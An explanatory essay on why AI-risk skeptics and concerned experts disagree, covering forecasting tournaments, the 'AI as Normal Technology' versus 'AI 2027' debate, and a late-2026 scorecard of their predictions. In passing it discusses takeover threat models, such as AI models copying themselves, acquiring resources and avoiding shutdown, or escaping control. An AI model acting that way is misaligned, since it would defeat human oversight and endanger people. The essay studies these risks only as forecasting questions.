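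Differences within a class can be more informative than its average. Humans arrived suddenly in the Americas and Australia, and 62 to 80 percent of the megafauna there went extinct. In Africa and Eurasia, where humans and their relatives had lived for much longer, the figure was 11 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI could improve very quickly and leave people no time to adapt. An optimist who expects slow progress could accept the parallel and find it reassuring. The two sides would then need evidence about how fast AI is improving, which the extinction record doesn't provide.

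## How did skeptics and concerned experts explain their disagreement in forecasting tournaments?

Disputes over reference classes mostly take place in essays and interviews, where people rarely give a probability and can ignore their opponents. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which superforecasters and experts had to give probabilities, explain them and answer people who disagreed. In the second study, both sides often appealed to precedents, so we can see how they used history to estimate probabilities.

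The first study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and half experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other summaries reverse those numbers. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk.

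In the tournament's four stages, participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. It could not score forecasts about 2100 for decades, so it also asked participants to predict one another's answers to the long-range questions, and it could score those predictions right away.

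| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

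Critics suggested that the tournament hadn't given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote afterward that his team had posted fewer and fewer comments as the tournament went on.

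### Eleven people on each side

The institute responded with a smaller study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and Rosenberg and Karger also published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

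The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. The two groups debated on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

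The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
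| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

This definition excludes futures in which AI permanently takes control but keeps billions of people alive. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65 to 55 percent, partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely.

None of the concerned participants raised their forecasts, and six lowered them, mostly for reasons other than the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six were encouraged by how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after GPT-4's release that March.

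Another of the six changed their forecast because of a precedent. This person had been reasoning from what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. They looked into the evidence, found that "my reference class was substantially less bleak than I initially thought", and lowered their forecast from 22.9 to 17.5 percent. This is the clearest case in either study of a precedent shaping a view, because the forecast changed when the person learned more about the history. But this was one person out of 22, and their new forecast was still more than a hundred times the median skeptic's.

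### Why neither group moved much

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The skeptics and concerned experts might have failed to understand each other's arguments, expected different things to happen by 2030, agreed about the near future but not the distant one, or disagreed about something more basic than AI.

To test for misunderstanding, the researchers asked everyone at the end to name the best three arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. For example, the concerned group knew that skeptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and skeptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody could yet align advanced AI with what people want.

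A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This is the direct answer to the skeptics' favorite argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

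The skeptics had also done extra reading on the case for concern and attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The study is good evidence that skeptics can hear the case for concern at length and remain unconvinced, but weaker evidence about how concerned people would respond to an equally thorough presentation of the skeptical case.

A bigger problem is that the institute sought participants who disagreed strongly and could defend their views well, and such people are probably harder to persuade than most. Their failure to converge is therefore weak evidence of how 80 hours of reading and argument would affect someone who had not yet made up their mind. For the same reason, the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent isn't an estimate of how far superforecasters and AI experts differ in general.

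Social ties may have helped sustain the disagreement. The institute found the concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, where many people take AI risk seriously. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25 to 6 percent, but the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. One skeptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

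This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared. Reasoning this way would be sensible, but it would still tend to preserve the disagreement, because each group discounts evidence that has persuaded only the other side.

Fatigue is a more plausible explanation for the 2022 result, since that tournament had 172 questions. In 2023 the participants had weeks to think about one main question, but they answered many of the others in about ten minutes. For one of these, they estimated the risk if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37 percent in the quick version and 17 percent when participants spent about an hour on it. Slightly different sets of people answered the two versions,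 but a change that large is a reason not to rely on any single quick forecast.

### The question that would close 5 percent of the gap

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the near future, they could wait a few years and see who was right. The participants and researchers therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. They came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising.

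One question about METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, brought the groups closer together than any other. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows how the answer would affect a typical pair, a skeptic and a concerned participant with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

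| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe at the start | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two forecasts in the second row into a single probability of about 22 percent. The expected gap after 2030 is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than at the start. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35 percent.

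The reduction comes entirely from the case in which testers don't find the abilities, which would reassure Yael. If testers did find them, the pair would move further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. Many other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent, but saw only a 1 percent chance that testers would find the abilities.

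Some of this is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't also think there is more than a 10 percent chance of learning something that will raise their estimate to 1 percent, because then their present estimate would have to be higher. Even so, the answer to a single question could in principle settle most of a large disagreement. Suppose both sides agreed that catastrophe would be almost certain if some event happened by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. If they disagreed only about whether the event would happen, they would agree about the risk as soon as they found out.

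People in the study were paid to look for a question like that for eight weeks, and none of them found one. Better questions may exist, but this is fair evidence that the dispute isn't mostly about the next few years.

Some evidence could increase the disagreement between the groups. If the five alignment researchers did not become less worried by 2030, the concerned group would become slightly more worried and the skeptics would ignore it. Since both groups expected that outcome, this question would increase the disagreement within a typical pair by about 10 percent.

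### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These harms, all caused by AI or its misuse, included extinction, a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, and a world in which people rate their own lives below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
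|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100 percent because each figure is a separate median. The last row implies a 40 percent chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. The concerned group put nearly all of that probability before 2100, as if the outcome would be settled this century, while the skeptics spread theirs over the whole period.

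The two groups also disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Yet both groups were about 90 percent sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

Skeptics gave several reasons why 350 years might separate these two events. They expected a long tail of important tasks to remain with people, much as self-driving cars handled ordinary roads long before unusual ones. They also thought machines would be slow to match what human bodies can do, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median skeptic put the chance that people would build such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely at 20.4 percent, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned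 participant.

The two sides disagree only partly about timing, because the 30 and 40 percent figures cover a list of very different outcomes. The groups gave similar forecasts for human misuse of AI making life miserable by 2100 (4 percent for skeptics and 2 percent for the concerned group). Their forecasts for AI deliberately causing extinction by then were hundreds of times apart, at about 0.02 percent for skeptics and 12 percent for the concerned group. The researchers didn't ask which outcomes the skeptics had in mind for later centuries, so much of the skeptics' 30 percent could be for bad futures short of extinction.

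The difficulty of killing the last few survivors doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100, the median forecast was 32 percent among the concerned experts and 1 percent among the skeptics.

### Slow change and the arrival of humans

Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, including many large mammals. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humanity would end after hundreds of thousands of years or that it would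 survive alongside something smarter.

Blake supported the skeptical view with earlier predictions of disaster, citing fears of overpopulation, the panic over Halley's Comet and the Year 2000 bug. He thought such predictions fail because the world is too complex for any theory to account for, so that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Blake chose these examples to support his own case, which weakens them as evidence, and whether the Year 2000 bug was a false alarm is disputed. He also mentioned nuclear war, but admitted that this case was not yet settled.

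A concerned participant called Wesley compared the possible loss of control to AI with "the same sort of thing that happened to other Homo- species". Skeptics also made comparisons with other species, but chose different ones. Claire had been thinking of AI and humanity as "us vs. ants", and pointed out that people mostly leave ants alone. Blake doubted that anyone would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Ike, also a skeptic, thought AI might kill people by accident, and compared this to "the extinction of many species that humans have caused without intent".

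The record of what humans did to other animals can support either skeptics or concerned experts. Mammoths were large, bred slowly and were worth hunting, while ants are small, numerous and usually not in the way. Humans reproduce slowly and need a lot of land and food, as mammoths did, but like ants they are spread over almost the whole planet.

Pascal, from the concerned group, asked the skeptics whether they would change their minds if AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1 percent of its resources. Flint said it would sway him, and Claire thought people might get rid of ants if doing so took so few resources. Whether the comparison with ants supports concern about AI then depends on how much power AI eventually has, and the comparison provides no evidence about that.

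The groups also drew on economic history. Kim, a skeptic, observed that many technologies have helped produce more of themselves without causing explosive growth. Books spread knowledge that made printing easier, trucks carried parts for other trucks, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips. Xander replied that the main limit on growth had been the supply of people to invent things, and that a new generation takes about 20 years to raise, while a data center could add digital workers much faster. This exchange made more progress than most because Xander identified a specific way AI might differ from Kim's precedents.

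The groups disagreed about economic growth, but agreeing on it wouldn't have brought them together, because participants also disagreed about what rapid growth would mean for AI risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2 percent. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, since very productive AI could also be very dangerous. Eight said it would make them less worried, because it would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI. The other four wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

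### Does a long argument make disaster less likely?

The difference in starting points became clearest in a recorded call between Blake and Wesley. Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car whose engine keeps getting more powerful and whose brakes don't work. He didn't find it reassuring that the driver hadn't crashed yet. Blake said a crash wouldn't surprise him, but that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between two particular mile markers. He suspected that people were focusing on this century because they happened to live in it.

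Blake also said he doubted that existing safeguards were sufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how anyone who believed this could put the risk at about one in a thousand. Blake answered that the future is complicated and could turn out in many ways, and Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?"

Wesley was right that if the future is too complicated to predict, we should avoid extreme probabilities, including very low ones. To justify one in a thousand, Blake also needs the record of human survival, and has to assume it still applies when something more capable than people exists. But Wesley went too far in saying that if we knew nothing, we should expect a universe of random gas. We do know something, including that billions of people will be trying to stay alive.

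Another concerned participant, Teshi, called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". A skeptic lists what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies the probabilities. With five steps at 30 percent each, the risk is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent. A concerned person lists what must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 80 percent each, the chance of survival is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, so the risk is 67 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the estimate can depend on which list a person makes.

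Both calculations are reliable only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. An AI system that has escaped control and acquired money is more likely to succeed at whatever it tries next, so a skeptic who estimates each step separately will underestimate the risk. The concerned group can make the same mistake, because a society that has solved one safety problem is probably better placed to solve another.

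One skeptic worked through a series of questions that Carlsmith had devised and got a probability about a hundredth of his existing 0.2 percent forecast. He settled on 0.1 percent because he disliked giving a probability close to zero to something so far in the future. Carlsmith's own estimate from his chain of premises was about 5 percent by 2070, and he later raised it to more than 10 percent.

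Rosenberg and colleagues see the concerned group's greater trust in multi-step theoretical arguments as part of a worldview. Readers of the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this. One pointed out that we would need to know whether concerned people also reason this way about other subjects. If they don't, their trust in these arguments might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

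Another reader suggested that the concerned side's arguments are long because anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it will happen. Skeptics can simply say that no technology has ever killed everyone and that supply chains have never run without people. Someone who replied accepted this explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and these had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records.

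The second reader seems mostly right, but the concerned group does have a precedent in the arrival of humans. Applying it to AI takes extra steps, as the premises of the gorilla problem show. Skeptics also have to assume that AI belongs with earlier technologies, which is easy to overlook because the comparison is so familiar. The superforecasters' records are also less relevant than they may appear. In one long-running competition where they did very well, questions were open for an average of 214 days, which is a poor test of judgment about 2100.

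Part of the difference may extend beyond AI. In the 2022 tournament, the experts also gave higher odds of extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats than the superforecasters did, though the gap was much wider for AI. That could reflect a difference in worldview, or it could be that people who already fear a particular disaster are more likely to make a career of studying it. A better test would be to have the same people debate a subject where precedent supported the concerned group, and see whether the two groups swapped styles of argument.

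### How the forecasts had done by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

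| AI progress by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. On these four questions, assuming that the world changes slowly would have led to poor forecasts.

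The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and again the experts were further off. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

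Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat the trend method. The institute notes that many of the questions suited these methods because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

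Skeptics expect the future to resemble the past, but extending a trend can give a very different forecast for AI. If a test score has been rising quickly, continuing the trend means predicting more rapid change, and several concerned participants in 2023 argued from trends in this way. A good record for trend extrapolation therefore doesn't favor slow change in AI. It also doesn't show what happens when AI becomes more capable than people, because there is no past trend in AI-caused extinctions to extend.

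The institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. This may partly be because 38 questions, many about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely, can't separate good forecasters from average ones very well. The AI questions alone might be more informative, but they test only one part of the case for concern. Someone could have predicted the Olympiad result exactly and still think, as most of the skeptical group did, that very capable AI will probably remain under human control for centuries.

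## Do rival analogies predict different events in the next few years?

Saying that AI will develop like electricity implies something even about next year, so rival analogies should lead to different forecasts that people can check. In 2023, skeptics and concerned experts looked for a near-term question that would settle their dispute and didn't find one. Two works published in April 2025 offer another chance to find one, because each explains in detail how its authors expect AI to develop and why.

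In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a scenario with specific dates in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about a year. Kokotajlo's team expects most controls to fail once AI systems are far more capable than people.

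### From a precedent to a prediction

To turn a precedent into a prediction, someone has to name the causal mechanism, work out what we should observe if it operates, set a date, and estimate how probable that observation is under each view. People usually skip the last step, though it determines whether the observation would be evidence for one view over another.

Even economists who expect AI to behave like earlier inventions should expect different effects depending on which invention they choose. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI to the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were still adopting it. The dynamo led to many further inventions and the microscope improved research itself, so their effects on growth lasted longer. An economist who favors the light bulb should therefore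 expect a temporary rise in productivity growth, while one who favors the microscope should watch the pace of discovery.

The table shows the steps for the two views in dispute. The thresholds and percentages are invented, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities.

| | Normal technology | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Electricity and the internet | No single invention; growth that feeds on itself |
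| Causal mechanism | Organizations need years to rebuild their work around a new technology | AI does AI research, which produces AI that does it faster |
| Observable consequence | AI barely shows up in national figures for growth and unemployment | AI makes a leading company's progress at least five times as fast as in 2024 |
| Date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Probability if the normal view is right | 95% | 2% |
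| Probability if the AI 2027 view is right | 70% | 50% |

The mechanism in the first column comes from the history of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* that electrification took about 40 years to produce large productivity gains because owners had to redesign their factories around it. They divide the process for AI into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organizations and laws then adapt.

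Later stages also feed back into earlier ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about 20 years to develop, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads before making the next. If most valuable work is more like driving than chess, faster computers won't much speed up the development of AI that can do it.

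*AI 2027* has no equally familiar precedent. Its authors come closest in their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, which draws a comparison to COVID-19 in early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth in cases and others pointed out that most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change quickly. Its proposed mechanism is that if AI does a growing share of AI research, each generation of AI takes less time to arrive than the last.

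With these invented numbers, weak national effects at the end of 2027 would be only 1.4 times as probable under the normal view as under the AI 2027 view. A fivefold acceleration would be 25 times as probable under the AI 2027 view as under the normal view. The prediction of weak effects follows from the history of electricity, but it is a poor test because people who hold the AI 2027 view mostly expect the same thing.

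### Two days in July 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. They tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, but to their surprise they found none.

Carlini then brought together Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland to write the essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected the world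 in early 2029 to look basically the same as when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own.

The six writers could agree on so much because both sides describe the years before human-level AI in the same way. The essay uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. All six expected AI to be a normal technology until then. It would spread gradually, and automating part of AI research would leave some other part as the bottleneck. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within a decade, nothing about the result would be normal.

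The two sides still disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive, and how. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would need a feedback loop with the real world that limits the pace of progress. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think companies will more likely than not build it within a decade by automating research. At the time of the essay, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

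Given those dates, a few uneventful years would be weak evidence. Lifland put half his probability after 2035, so an ordinary 2028 would not surprise him and would do little to support his opponents. The *AI 2027* team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. Any difference between the two views' predictions before strong AGI should appear in that run-up, most plausibly inside the AI companies.

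### Who has to describe 2035?

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave a further reason for not supplying the forecasts their opponents want. They wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what 2027 will look like, and they answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to write a scenario, because they think such forecasting is meaningful only within their opponents' worldview. In their own view, the outcome depends on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

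Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody should join their side out of disappointment with a new model, as some readers did after GPT-5, or leave it because of a breakthrough. This is consistent with their claim that the effects of AI will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, and it rules out many bad arguments on both sides. It also makes their view hard to test, since it excludes most of the evidence that arrives quickly. The view is even harder to test because they call it "as much a prescription as a prediction". If companies gave AI too much autonomy and lost control of it, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that people had ignored their advice, but their description of the future would still have been wrong.

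Declining to write a story about 2045 seems reasonable, but it would be harder to defend not giving a probability for a dated event, because a person can be very unsure about the future and still say whether an event would surprise them. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept some testing. In the original essay they offered some predictions to show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, and they are developing measures that would warn people when AI agents reach important thresholds.

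Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already replied to the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He complained that his team couldn't get a timeline from Narayanan and Kapoor. He guessed from their comparison with industrialization and electricity that they meant a gap of 50 to 100 years, but admitted that this was his own estimate.

Alexander mainly objects that the electricity precedent describes cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had illustrated why medicine adopts AI slowly with a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Alexander, a doctor, answered with a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They hadn't waited for a hospital to buy it, because a doctor can consult a chatbot as readily as a colleague, whereas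 factory owners could not start using electricity so easily.

This difference is real, but it proves less than Alexander wants it to. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has adopted AI, but the hospital may still see the same number of patients with the same staff. Electric lighting also spread faster than electric factories did. His better point is that *AI 2027* depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, followed by governments and the military, and not on adoption by hospitals. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the usual barriers to adoption are lowest for them.

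Alexander also disputes the speed limits. Engineers needed decades to teach a car to drive, but a teenager learns in a few months of irregular practice, so the long delay reflects how much data today's methods need. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager wouldn't have to wait decades for feedback. Alexander doesn't prove that AI will become that efficient, but he does show that the Waymo example is about certain systems and can't by itself establish a limit on all of them.

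Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had mistaken his own cruxes for theirs. He was surprised that they had written so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems and a better design can't remove them. But they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. They also thought the field was "nowhere close" to it, a claim about AI companies that people can check.

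### The score in December 2026

Most of the predictions that have been resolved so far either were made by both sides or, if wrong, would count against only the side that made them.

| Prediction | Who made it | Result so far | Separates the views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In early 2029, AI can't independently discover new science | Both | Failed in 2026 | A little |
| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at geopolitical forecasting | Narayanan and Kapoor | Holding, in a near tie | Not yet |
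| AI spreads through the economy gradually until strong AGI | Both | Holding in national figures | Hardly |
| Dated milestones for 2025 | *AI 2027* authors | About 75% of the predicted pace | Hardly |
| Before strong AGI, research accelerates, but not dramatically | Both | In doubt at one company | Yes, if the measurement is right |

**New science.** The joint prediction failed more than two years before its deadline. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude.

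The manuscripts are a better counterexample to a claim about *independent* discovery than the more famous Riemann proof. Alpöge guided Claude's approach on the proof until near the end. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The two sides made this mistake together, but Kokotajlo's team was less confident. They wrote that they agreed "only barely" with the joint essay's picture of early 2029, so a failed prediction should have surprised them less. Narayanan and Kapoor's own mechanism also allows fast progress in mathematics. Their speed limits apply to knowledge that requires experiments on people or organizations, such as drug trials. A computer can check a proof without waiting for anyone, which makes mathematics more like AlphaZero's chess than Waymo's driving. The result is therefore strong evidence against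 what they predicted, but only weak evidence against their reason for expecting slow economic change.

Experts in general were also too cautious. In 2025 the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave about a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that is about a 4 percent chance in the first year. This is evidence that AI is advancing faster than informed people expected, whichever historical analogy they preferred.

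Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable and that good human teams are already close to the limit. Alexander agreed that there must be a limit but saw no reason to put it at the human level. He pointed out that the same reasoning in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters and then teams of superforecasters have since surpassed.

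The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that. AFP reported that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

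A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, treats the forecasting prediction, and a similar one about persuasion, as already falsified or about to be. That is premature for forecasting, where AI has caught up with strong human teams but has not clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that it would not pass them. We would see a near tie if both were approaching the same limit, but also, for a short time, if AI were on its way past. AI closed a 20-point gap in a year, which makes the second explanation easy to believe, but the next few rounds will be better evidence than all the earlier ones. If the tie lasts through several better generations of AI, a limit near the human level will look much more likely.

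The prediction could become difficult to score, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect human ability to grow as people use AI to improve their own forecasts. A human team that is allowed to consult the best AI system can copy its answers and never do much worse. The prediction's original wording allowed only "simple automated tools", and the test is fair only if that restriction stays.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure in its table for the next best models.

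Neither side had made a prediction about this index. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that benchmarks reveal little about professional work. They cite GPT-4's reported score in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which tests recall of legal knowledge much more than the practice of law. That criticism applies less to this index, because it uses projects that someone paid for. A sixteenfold improvement in 13 months also fits poorly with the idea that AI can improve at practical work only as fast as companies deploy it. But the index measures whether AI can do a project, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how long clients take to reorganize once it can. The rise is compatible with both views, but somewhat more probable under the AI 2027 view.

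The two sides disagree about current AI adoption as much as about future adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent of adults within three years, but people who bought one probably used it much more than people use generative AI. Alexander cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Someone who accepts both studies can call adoption slow or fast, depending on whether they consider hours or users more important.

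Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about AI's slow effects on jobs. He had cited national figures showing average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan expected these results, but *AI 2027* also expected them before strong AGI, so they do little to settle the argument.

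Thompson was much more worried about misuse, and in replying to him Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which an organization adopts a technology. Their precedent, the history of electrification, therefore gives a reason to expect slow productivity growth, but no reason to expect a similar delay before someone uses AI in a serious cyberattack. For that danger, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a separate argument about strengthening society's defenses.

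In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75 percent in July. They thought most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice.

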